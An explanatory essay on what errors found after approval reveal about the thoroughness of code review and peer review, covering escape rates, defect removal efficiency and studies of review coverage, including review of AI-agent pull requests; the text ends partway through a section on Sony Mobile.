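# What Errors Found After Approval Reveal About the Quality of Review

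## What does it mean to judge a review by the errors it let through?

In code review, someone, usually not the author, reads a proposed change to a program before it is accepted. Most software teams do this through pull requests, in which an author submits a change, a reviewer comments on it and approves it, and someone then merges it into the main code. Scientific journals have a similar process, in which referees read manuscripts. In both fields, reviewers miss some errors that are found later, and people commonly treat these errors as a sign of how carefully the reviewer read.

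Suppose a developer approves forty pull requests in one day, all submitted by AI coding agents (programs that carry out a programming task from a written instruction). Within a month, three of the forty need repair. Do those repairs show that the developer approved the whole batch without reading it? If the other thirty-seven cause no trouble, does that show the developer read them?

Forty approvals in a day is high but plausible. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, with Claude, the company's model, writing every line. He was submitting those pull requests, not approving them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, counted about 74 merges into its main repository on a peak weekday in April 2026, up from about 30 in early 2025. Our developer's forty approvals would be more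 than half of that company-wide total. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

### From submission to release

Review is only one of several chances to catch an error before users meet it. The author, or whoever directs the agent, can read and run the code before submitting it. Once the pull request is open, automated checks run the test suite and scan for known kinds of fault. The next step is review, which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes as a process in which one or more reviewers inspect the changed lines and comment on them, and the author answers and revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change. Once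 merged, the change may not work with what colleagues have merged in the meantime, and rerunning the tests on the combined code catches some of these problems. After the merge, further tests and a gradual release to a few users at a time can still stop an error before it does much harm.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) traces one fairly typical pull request through this sequence at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. The 922-line change passed the required check. A script then brought it up to date with the main code, that final version was approved, the check passed again, and the change was merged less than a minute later. One security test ran only after the merge, and any push to the production branch went live automatically.

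An error that reaches users has got past the author and several rounds of testing as well as the reviewer. A team with excellent tests can have few errors in production even if its reviewers are careless.

Approval also doesn't mean that the code is free of errors. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues report in *Investigating Code Review Quality* that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, advises reviewers to approve a change if they believe that it does no harm and has appropriate tests. A reviewer can apply that standard honestly and still approve a change that contains an error.

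An *escape* is an error in the work at approval that somebody found afterwards. The *escape rate* is the number of escapes found within a stated period, divided by the number of approved changes. If each of the three repairs corrected one such error, the developer's escape rate at one month is three in forty, or 7.5%. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in submitted work that reviewers find before approval. *Nominal review*, which most developers call rubber-stamping, is approval with little or no examination of the work.

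The example determines the escape rate but not the catch rate. The forty pull requests may have arrived with thirty errors, and the developer may have had twenty-seven of them corrected, a catch rate of 90%. Or they may have arrived with three errors, and the developer may have read nothing and caught none. Either way, three errors needed repair later. A short formula relates the two rates, but using it requires knowing how many errors the pull requests arrived with.

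### What an approval leaves on record

An approval contains very little evidence of how closely the reviewer examined the code. On GitHub, the largest platform for pull requests, it consists of an account, a version of the code, a state such as "approved", and a time. These don't show which files, if any, the reviewer opened.

At Bashi, even the account that approved a change was a poor guide to who had reviewed it. Manji, the firm's technical lead, ran many AI agents through his own GitHub login. From 3 to 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main code, excluding automated dependency updates. Every one had a valid approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval was one that an agent had submitted in Manji's name. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to an agent instructed to review adversarially,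 and he kept no record of which were which. These figures come from one engineering team of three people, so they don't show how common the practice is, but they do show that a valid approval can record either a person's decision or an agent's.

Written comments are also hard to use as evidence of review quality, although they look more promising. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. The researchers had to count these as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish a reviewer who read the code and approved it without comment from one who never looked. The 61% also partly reflects which projects use agents. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, the agent ones were reviewed slightly more often (71% against 65%).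 Where people did comment, the researchers first tried to separate real criticism from remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), but their annotators disagreed so often that they merged the two categories.

A fast merge can suggest a careless review, but it doesn't prove one. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that in one curated set of merged agent pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being created. Six minutes is ample for reviewing a one-line change but far too short for a 922-line change, and the researchers could not tell which merges a bot had carried out. The person who merges may also have read the code before the pull request existed. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests by who handled them, and in 78.9% a single developer reviewed, fixed and merged the code, according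 to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Acceptance rates don't help distinguish careful handling from careless handling either, since pull requests with one human handler were merged about as often as those with several (81.2% and 80.3%).

Better evidence that reviewers read a change has to come from outside the approval. Meta (2022) collected some. Its engineers wanted faster reviews but worried that the push would encourage rubber-stamping, so they also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and would have treated a fall as a warning. But a change can be open on a screen without anyone reading it, and outsiders rarely have such data. Reviewers can also be asked directly. In a survey that Newman and colleagues ran at a large software company in the summer of 2026, 47% of respondents said that since AI-assisted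 authoring began they more often gave a less thorough review than they had wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. This is worrying about reviewers in general, but it doesn't help identify which particular approvals were nominal.

### Five kinds of later evidence

So people judge a review by what happens to the work afterwards. They use five kinds of event as evidence, and each can occur even when the reviewer did nothing wrong.

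A *revert* is a commit (a saved change to the code) that undoes an earlier one. The version-control system stores it with a date. Among 44,595 Mozilla commits, nearly all from 2013, Kononenko and colleagues counted 2,825 that were reverted, or 6.3%. Developers also revert sound code, for instance when the company drops the feature it belonged to.

*Churn* is code that developers change or delete soon after writing it. Analysts compute it from the version history, but they use different periods and formulas. One source is GitClear, a company whose churn figures are often cited in arguments about AI-written code. Some churn is intentional, as when a developer building a feature in small steps rewrites last week's code.

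A *follow-up fix* corrects a fault that a particular earlier change introduced. The developer usually includes the bug report's number in the description of the fix, and researchers use that number to work back to the earlier change. Mozilla's tracker gives the same kind of number to requests for new features. Kononenko and colleagues could not tell these requests from bug reports, so they treated every numbered change as a fix. Their data could therefore count sound code as faulty if someone later extended it.

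*Post-release bugs and incidents* are failures in the running product. Users report the bugs, and the engineers on duty write up the incidents, such as outages or data loss. The cause may lie outside the code, as when an external service changes its behaviour and breaks code that was correct when it was approved.

A *retraction* is the withdrawal of a published paper. The journal's editor issues a notice at the authors' request or after an inquiry. Some retractions have nothing to do with the referees, such as when a publisher prints the same article twice by mistake.

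Only some of these events are escapes, so someone has to sort them. If one of the three repairs in the example only reverted a feature the company no longer wanted, the escape rate drops from 7.5% to 5%, even though the developer reviewed the changes in the same way.

### The origin of the measure in software inspection

Software developers have long counted both the errors a review catches and the errors found afterwards. Michael Fagan came to IBM's programming work from hardware, where, as he later recalled, engineers who found an error in finished silicon had to scrap the pieces, correct the design and run the lot again. He brought the same concern with early detection to programs. His 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a formal procedure in which a team of about four people, with a trained moderator, prepares individually and then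 meets to go through every piece of logic, solely to find errors. The moderator lists each error by type and severity and checks that the author corrects it. Newman and colleagues note that modern code review evolved as a lightweight alternative to this procedure.

Fagan also defined "error detection efficiency", an older name for the catch rate, as the percentage of all the errors in a product before inspection that the inspection finds. His example was a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and the preparations for acceptance testing found another 8 per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more. The inspections had therefore found 38 out of 46 errors per thousand statements, an efficiency of 82%. Fagan called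 them "obviously very thorough" because of that figure and the absence of errors in the acceptance test and later use.

The denominator is unreliable because no one knows how many errors a program contains. Fagan used the number found by the end of six months. If another ten per thousand statements had remained undiscovered, the true figure would have been 38 out of 56, or 68%. The result also came from a single small program, and Fagan was reporting on a method he had invented.

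Still, unlike most people looking at forty approvals, Fagan knew what the inspectors had found, because they wrote it down, and how fast they had worked. The Aetna team inspected code at 539 statements an hour. If each changed line counts as a statement, which is a rough assumption, a team at that pace would need about an hour and three-quarters for Bashi's 922-line pull request, and some 68 hours for forty like it. Today the list of errors found before approval is often missing or unusable, so we have to judge the review by the later errors alone.

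People draw two inferences from the errors a review let through. The first is that many such errors mean the review was weak. Kononenko and colleagues write that post-release defects "raise red flags about the quality of code reviews". They counted a Mozilla review as having missed a bug whenever they traced a later fix to the change it had approved, and by that measure 54% of the reviews missed bugs. Consultants reason the same way. The Process Group's *Ready to Ship?* describes a client whose defects mostly reached its customers, and blames both ad hoc peer review and testing and programmers who had not checked for invalid input. The programmers' part matters because poor code will raise the number of missed errors even if the reviewers do their work as well as reviewers elsewhere.

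The other inference, which Fagan drew at Aetna, is that review was sound if it missed few errors. By that reasoning, our developer reviewed thirty-seven of the forty approved changes soundly. But an approved change may cause no trouble because the reviewer removed its errors, because it never had any, or because nobody has yet run the part of the program that contains them.

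## When does an escape rate show how much scrutiny a review gave?

A team records an escape only after four things happen. A change contains an error, the reviewer misses it, somebody runs into it later, and somebody traces it back to the change. The reviewer's care directly affects only the second step.

Let *D* be the number of errors in every 100 submitted changes, and *c* the catch rate. Let *F* be the share of the missed errors that anyone has found so far, and *a* the share of those that developers trace to the right change. Assume that reviewers approve every change once its author has repaired the errors they found, so that 100 submitted changes become 100 approved ones. The reviewers catch *Dc* errors and miss the other *D*(1 − *c*). Multiplying by *F* gives the missed errors that have come to light, and multiplying by *a* gives those that the team can count against a particular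 approval:

*E* = *D*(1 − *c*)*Fa*

*E* is the escape rate per 100 approved changes. Suppose 100 changes arrive with 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, or 12. Half of the 8 they miss have since been found, and developers have traced 80% of those 4 to the right change, so *E* is 3.2. The table compares this team with two other imaginary teams that have the same *F* and *a*.

| Errors per 100 changes (*D*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Caught in review | Missed | Found so far (*F* = 0.5) | Traced (*a* = 0.8), which is *E* |
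|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0% | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |

All three teams have the same escape rate. Given *F* and *a*, that rate shows that 8 errors per 100 changes got past the reviewers, but not whether they caught twelve others, two others or none. *D* could be any value from 8 upwards, and the catch rate is 1 − 8/*D*. To work out the catch rate, a team needs a separate estimate of *D*, for instance from a second review of a sample of the same changes.

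All three catch rates are plausible. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that programmers who reviewed their own code found 62% of the errors they had made while coding. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which surveys older research on code inspection, cites an experiment in which individuals found 23% of the errors that researchers had planted. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool had no review or comment from anyone else. The catch rate for those was zero unless the contributors had checked their own work. Unreviewed merges are unusual in many projects, though. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) computed their share of merges for each project, and the median was near zero in every month, for both agents' and people's pull requests.

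### A better author can hide a worse review

The team that catches nothing has the same escape rate as the team that catches 60% because its authors submit 8 errors per 100 changes instead of 20. An author's care had a similar effect at the client that The Process Group describes. A team of five inspected seven of the client's modules and found few severe errors in one that customers already had, because its author had built in checks for bad input. Anyone who judged the client's ad hoc reviews by that module would have overrated them.

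AI agents can lower *D* in a similar way, since *D* counts only the errors that reach the reviewer. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session transcripts behind a program written entirely by AI. Of the 105 times Claude generated code, 15 produced errors that never reached a commit. Eight were errors in the tests, four were in the code, and three were failures to update the tests after a correct change. An agent that gets better at testing and repairing its work before submitting it will reduce the escape rate even if the reviewer behaves as before.

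The same ambiguity arises in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for AI companies. It recommends that they record the defects in AI-generated research output, how severe each one was, and whether it was found during review, after review or in production. According to the paper, a rise in defects would suggest that oversight was falling short, but if the level of oversight had stayed constant, the rise could mean that the output now needed more of it. In the formula, the first explanation corresponds to a fall in *c* and the second to a rise in *D*.

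*D* and *c* can also move together. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. It interprets this to mean that projects decide what to review by how risky it looks. If they judge the risk well, the unreviewed changes will have a low escape rate because they had few errors to begin with.

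Escape rates can show how the scrutiny of two reviewers compares when everything else is equal. If a team assigns changes at random to two reviewers and follows up both sets in the same way, *D*, *F* and *a* are the same on average for both. They cancel when one escape rate is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of the shares of errors the two reviewers missed. If one reviewer's rate is 3.2 and the other's is 6.4, the second missed twice as large a share. This ratio doesn't determine their catch rates, which could be 60% and 20%, or 90% and 80%.

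Such a comparison also needs many escapes. With three repairs in forty approvals, our developer's underlying rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 20%, assuming the changes are independent. *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, a set of lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, similarly warns that defect counts in general can be so small that random variation masks a real difference.

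### Defect removal efficiency

The three imaginary teams differ in how many errors their reviewers caught, which the escape rate leaves out. If the reviewers kept a list, as Fagan's inspectors did, the team can calculate its *defect removal efficiency*, the number of errors found in review divided by the total found in review and after approval. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, applies the measure to everything a company does before release, including testing. In his example, developers find 90 defects and customers report another 10 within 90 days, so the efficiency is 90%.

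The team whose reviewers caught 12 errors has recorded 3.2 escapes, so its calculated catch rate is 12 divided by 15.2, or 79%. Its true catch rate is 60%. The reviewers recorded all 12 errors they caught, but the denominator leaves out 4.8 of the 8 they missed. Nobody has found 4 of these yet, and developers found the other 0.8 but didn't trace them to the right change.

The efficiency is *c*/(*c* + (1 − *c*)*Fa*). It does not depend on *D*, so it is much more useful than the escape rate for judging reviewers. It ranks the three teams correctly, at 79%, 38% and 0%. A team that knew *F* and *a* could correct it by dividing the 3.2 recorded escapes by 0.4 to recover the 8 missed errors. Without that correction, the efficiency overstates the share of errors caught for any team that catches some errors and overlooks or fails to trace some of its escapes. The review that scored 79% would have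 scored 88% if only a quarter of the missed errors had come to light instead of half, and 100% if the team had never looked for its escapes.

The length of the counting period therefore matters. Jones notes that the International Software Benchmark Standards Group stops counting errors 30 days after release, while he counts for 90, and that its efficiency figures are higher as a result. Krishnan, in a paper on measuring software quality, objects that the measure also ignores how many customers use the product. Errors in a program with ten users may go unnoticed for years, which would make its reviewers look excellent.

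Published figures fit this pattern. Like Fagan's 82% at Aetna, the 86% that *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites from a 1983 study of inspections was calculated using the errors found later. Detection rates are usually lower when researchers plant the errors and so know how many there are. In the experiment where individuals found 23% of the planted errors, the average team of three found 44% and the best team found 63%. Incomplete denominators probably explain part of the gap, though people in an experiment also differ from inspectors at work in many ways. Incomplete denominators may also inflate Jones's averages of 85% for formal code inspections and 50% for informal peer reviews.

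Repairs can make careful reviewers look worse, because some repairs introduce new errors. In one worked example, Jones assumes that 7% of repairs do so. If the first imaginary team makes 12 repairs at that rate, it adds 0.84 of an error per 100 changes. If the reviewers miss those errors too, the team's escape rate rises from 3.2 to about 3.5. The team that caught nothing made no repairs, so its rate stays at 3.2.

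### Obvious and subtle errors

Missing a password printed in plain text reflects worse on a reviewer than missing a fault that appears only when two users save a file at the same instant. The discussion so far has counted every error the same.

The way to make this precise is with odds. Take the probability that a particular review was nominal and divide it by the probability that it was careful. When an escape from that review comes to light, multiply the odds by

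(1 − *c* for a nominal review) / (1 − *c* for a careful review)

where *c* is now the chance of catching that kind of error. This is the chance that a nominal review would miss the error, divided by the chance that a careful one would. *D* doesn't appear, because the error is known to have been there. The calculation does assume that the error was equally likely to come to light after either kind of review, and that reviewers don't tend to skim the changes that contain this kind of error.

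Suppose a nominal review catches an obvious error 10% of the time, perhaps by luck, and a careful review catches it 95% of the time. If the error escapes, the odds that the review was nominal are multiplied by 0.90/0.05, or 18. For a subtle error that the two kinds of review catch 2% and 20% of the time, the factor is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. A manager who had thought there was a 20% chance that the approval was nominal (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to 82% after one obvious error escapes, but only to 23% after one subtle error does. It would take about fourteen subtle errors, each missed independently by the same review, to move the odds as far as one obvious error.

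A subtle error that the reviewer *caught* is far more informative. A careful review is ten times as likely as a nominal one to catch such an error (20% against 2%), so one recorded catch divides the odds that the review was nominal by ten. This is another reason to keep a list of what reviewers find.

Reviewers can miss even an obvious error. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them working developers, each reviewed a code change containing one of two security flaws. Both flaws came from failing to check what a user had typed. One was SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability in which an attacker types text that alters a database query. The other was a quantity that the program accepted without checking that it made sense. Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%), but only 14 of the other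 66 found the unchecked quantity (21%). The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. Another 13 people found the injection, and another 7 found the unchecked quantity.

After the warning, the number who had missed the injection fell from 28 to 15, and the number who had missed the quantity fell from 52 to 45. If the warned review stands in for a careful one and the unwarned review for a less careful one, the factors are 1.9 and 1.2. The injection, a textbook flaw, is the better evidence, as expected, but its factor is far below 18. The researchers had excluded anyone who left no remarks, so the unwarned reviewers had done more than a nominal review. But 35% of them missed the injection at first. Even someone who approved everything unread, and therefore missed it every time, would give a factor of only 1/0.35,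 or 2.9, compared with these reviewers. To get a factor of 18, one has to be confident that a careful reviewer would almost never have missed the error.

Referees of scientific papers miss conspicuous errors too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it, to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them. An error can look glaring once it has been pointed out, so the catch rates in the odds calculation should come from experiments like this one, where possible,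 and not from a manager's impression after the event.

A single review can also be careful in one place and cursory in another. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed the same code change with its files in one of two orders. When the file containing one bug came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The difference for a second bug was weaker and could have been chance. On average, participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The bug was equally difficult in both positions, so its escape from the last file is better evidence of where the reviewer ran short of time or patience than of whether they were generally careful.

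### The same hours spread over more changes

When agents multiply the number of pull requests, reviewers have less time for each one. For example, a team with ten reviewer hours a week can spend 30 minutes on each of 20 changes, but only 3 minutes on each of 200.

The best-known evidence on review speed comes from formal inspections. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they covered 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 lines an hour and 0.8% at 750. These are errors found per line, not shares of the errors present, and inspectors may have gone faster through cleaner code. But multiplying each percentage by the speed gives roughly six errors an hour in all three cases. If reviewers find a roughly fixed number of errors per hour regardless of how much they cover, reviewing ten times as many changes in the same hours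 would cut the share of errors caught to about a tenth of what it was.

The next table shows some possibilities, again with invented numbers and with *F* still at 0.5 and *a* at 0.8. The catch rate falls slightly less this time, from 60% to 10%.

| Changes reviewed in ten hours | Errors per 100 changes (*D*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Errors missed | Escapes recorded | Escape rate per 100 (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
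| 20 | 20 | 60% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 60% | 16 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 36 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 9 | 10% | 16.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

If the reviewers somehow keep catching 60% in 3 minutes, the team records ten times as many escapes, but the escape rate stays the same and the review of each change is as good as before. A rising count shows only that more errors are reaching users, which may be a serious problem in itself. If the catch rate instead falls to 10%, the count rises more than twentyfold and the rate a little more than doubles. If the authors also improve, so that *D* falls to 9, both the count and the rate are almost the same as they would be if the reviewers had kept catching 60% and *D* had not fallen.

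The escape rate can also rise only so far. If a team's reviewers catch 60% of errors and then stop reading altogether, its escape rate grows by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, with the other quantities fixed. If they were catching only 20%, the rate grows by just a quarter, so the loss of a weaker review is harder to detect from the escapes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89%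 to 68%, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen.

Yet the change barely showed in the company's reverts. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 each developer was opening 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds, so reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests.

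The missing human comments may still have been useful. Automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, and may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. Developers, or their AI tools, may also have been submitting better code. *F* and *a* may have been low too, since He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents, and that rising volume dilutes them. This dilution happens partly because a revert often undoes a change from an earlier month, so when volume is growing, reverts are divided by a larger number of changes than the batch they came from. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, and say that they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly. If the company's reviewers had been catching only a fifth of the errors that lead to reverts, ending human review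 entirely would have raised the revert share by no more than a quarter, which a modest improvement in the submitted code could have offset.

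## Does more thorough code review lead to fewer later defects?

Reviewers who catch a larger share of errors necessarily let fewer through. A project's records don't contain the catch rate, but they do contain signs of thoroughness, such as whether anyone other than the author approved a change, how long the approval took, and whether anyone commented. If later errors are good evidence of poor review, changes whose reviews look thorough by these signs should cause fewer errors. Several research groups tested this on large software projects between 2014 and 2020, before AI coding agents came into use, so the code they studied was written by people.

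### Reviewed and unreviewed code

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases of three open-source projects in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, one of VTK, which draws 3D graphics, and one of ITK, which analyses images. All three projects used Gerrit, a review tool that gives each change an identifier, so the researchers could match code to its review. They had hoped to include Android and the office suite LibreOffice, but could match only 2% and 14% of those projects' changes to reviews.

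For each component, meaning a directory of source files, the researchers counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release. They then calculated *coverage*, the share of the component's changes that went through review, and *participation*, which they measured in three ways: the shares of changes that only the author had approved, that nobody else had commented on, and that reviewers had approved at more than 200 lines an hour. They timed reviews from when the author uploaded the change, so a change that a reviewer first opened after a week and then read for ten seconds would count as unhurried.

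An extended version, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* (2016), added reviewers' expertise and reported a significant link between that and defects too. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures of expertise. One is the number of changes that none of the component's main authors had written or approved, and the other is the number of changes to the component that the reviewer had written or reviewed before.

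Large, busy components have more defects however people review them, so McIntosh and colleagues used regression. A regression is a formula that predicts each component's defects from several measures at once, giving each measure the weight that brings the predictions closest to the real counts. By including size, complexity, earlier defects, amount of recent change and number of authors, the researchers could in effect compare components that were alike in those respects but whose reviews differed. They then tried removing each measure in turn and kept only those whose removal made the fit significantly worse.

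Coverage passed this test in two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The researchers estimated that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component would have at least one post-release defect if reviewers had seen less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had seen less than 6%. These estimates make the effect look larger than it is, because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of a tenth of a defect became one defect.

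The next table, calculated from the paper's raw counts, shows how many components had at least one post-release defect.

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

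In Qt 5.0.0, reviewers had seen every change to 87% of the components that turned out to have defects, only slightly below the 90% for all components. Full review was associated with fewer defective components in both Qt releases and with more in VTK and ITK. When McIntosh and colleagues compared the numbers of defects, full review had a significant advantage only in Qt 5.1.0. Yet review coverage was not a significant predictor in the regression for that release, presumably because other measures, such as the number of occasional authors, already accounted for the difference.

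ITK's figures are probably weak evidence about review, because only 8 of its 352 commits were not reviewed. Unless those eight commits touched dozens of directories, many of the 93 other components must not have changed during the period, which would also explain why so few of them had defects.

The results for participation were more consistent. McIntosh and colleagues tested it using only components with full coverage, which left too few in VTK to analyse. In all three remaining releases, components had more defects when reviewers had approved more of the changes without discussion. Self-approval was associated with more defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and hasty approval only in Qt 5.1.0. The paper's estimate of up to five additional defects applies to Qt 5.0.0 components where at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors, and it too is rounded up. The finding about discussion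 is better evidence that cursory review lets defects through, because it held in every release the researchers could test.

### How much do review measures add?

Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis using the original Qt data, which McIntosh supplied. They thought ITK's 24 defective components were too few to model reliably, so they used six releases of Google's Chrome browser instead. They then fitted the regressions with and without the review measures.

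Adding the review measures hardly changed the model's fit. In Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects between components when it included these measures and 61% when it didn't. In Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%, and the differences in Chrome were also small. The best predictors were the number of earlier defects, the size of the component and the number of authors, as in most earlier research on predicting defects.

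Two teams could analyse the same data and disagree largely because the measures overlap. A large component tends to have more authors, changes and reviews, and a regression can't reliably separate the effects of measures that rise and fall together. Researchers therefore keep one measure from each closely correlated group and discard the rest, along with any measure that the others can predict almost perfectly. Choosing which to keep is partly a matter of judgement. For example, the extended study discarded earlier defects from its Qt 5.0 model as redundant, while Krutauz and colleagues found that they were not and kept them. The original text was also ambiguous about which variables to convert to logarithms.

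The influence of the review measures also varied across projects. Typical discussion length was among the most influential measures in both Qt releases but made no significant difference in Chrome. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their results with McIntosh, who told them he didn't believe review measures could dominate the traditional ones. So he and the replicators disagree less than their papers suggest. His team had asked whether review has any detectable link with defects once other things are equal, while the replicators asked how much knowing about review improves defect prediction.

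Reviewers may catch many errors even if measures of review improve prediction only slightly. Chrome requires a review of every change, and most Qt components had full coverage. If every component gets much the same review, review can't explain why one has more defects than another, however many errors it removes from all of them. Including earlier defects in the model may also hide part of review's effect. A component with habitually careless reviewers will probably have had many defects before the release too, so a measure of carelessness will barely improve the predictions of a model that already includes those defects.

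The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to judge reviewers by later defects. Given that result, if one component had six defects after release and another had none, the components' size, history and authors would be a much better first explanation than how people reviewed them.

Krutauz and colleagues also built a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which measures have a direct statistical link to defects and which are linked only through other measures. With the Qt and Chrome data combined, only three had a direct link: earlier defects, size, and the number of authors who each contributed less than 5% of the changes. Changes without discussion were linked to defects indirectly, because they were more common in components that had already had many defects. The network doesn't establish causation. Its arrows ran from some review measures to earlier defects, but the researchers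 thought the reverse more plausible, since a component with a bad record probably attracts more scrutiny.

### The reviewer's workload and experience

A component combines the work of many reviewers, so these results can't show whether a particular approval was careless. The Mozilla study by Kononenko and colleagues comes closer because it looked at individual reviews. It found that 54% of them missed bugs, and the share was almost the same in each of the three largest modules. Feature requests probably inflate this figure, but it can still help compare reviewers if those requests affect everyone's changes about equally.

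Reviewers with longer queues of waiting requests missed bugs more often, and reviewers who had completed more reviews missed them less often. Both patterns held for Mozilla as a whole and for each of the three modules, but the effects were modest. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the paper's coefficients imply that a reviewer with a queue ten times as long was about 4 percentage points more likely to miss a bug, and one who had completed ten times as many reviews was about 3 points less likely to. A tenfold increase in the number of changed lines raised the chance by about 23 points. In Firefox for Android, the effects of queue length and experience were larger, at about 10 and 9 points.

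The link with queues could arise because reviewers with more changes to review have less time for each one. It could also arise because Mozilla sends the hardest changes to its most sought-after reviewers.

Mozilla's "super reviews" provide better evidence that scrutiny helps. Changes to the browser's core infrastructure need this additional review from a small group of highly experienced developers. Across the whole project, changes with a super review were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to have introduced a bug than otherwise similar changes. This large difference is especially persuasive because changes to core infrastructure should, if anything, be riskier than others. The difference was larger in the Core module, but Firefox showed no significant effect, and Firefox for Android had no super reviews.

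In all four sets of data, reviewers missed fewer bugs when more people joined the discussion. But in two of them, reviewers who wrote more comments missed slightly more bugs. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who comments a lot may be very concerned about the change. If so, many comments are a sign of a difficult change as much as of a careful review. All these measures together explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in which reviews missed bugs.

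Familiarity with the code may matter more than general experience. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) studied only modules with full review coverage, from two releases of Qt and four of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. They identified the contributors who had each written no more than 5% of a module's changes and done no more than 5% of its reviewing. In five of the six releases, modules with a higher proportion of these contributors were more likely to have a defect after release. In four releases, modules were less likely to have defects if more of their contributors had written little but reviewed a lot.

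This suggests that people who regularly review a module come to know it well enough to prevent defects. But the number of contributors may explain the result more simply. Fewer than twenty people can each have written more than 5% of a module's changes, and the same limit applies to reviewing, so if a hundred people contribute, most will count as minor contributors. The proportion of minor contributors therefore rises with the total number of contributors, and the two were so closely correlated that Thongtanunam and colleagues had to leave the total out of their model. They didn't include earlier defects either. Krutauz and colleagues found the number of authors and earlier defects to be among the strongest predictors, so these may account for at least part of the apparent effect of expertise.

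### Reviews that leave few traces

The usual measures of review were even worse at predicting defects at Sony Mobile, whose phone software combines its own code with code from outside suppliers. In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) tried to predict which components would have defects after release. Neither the share of changes reviewed, the number of self-approvals, the speed of review nor the amount of discussion improved the predictions.

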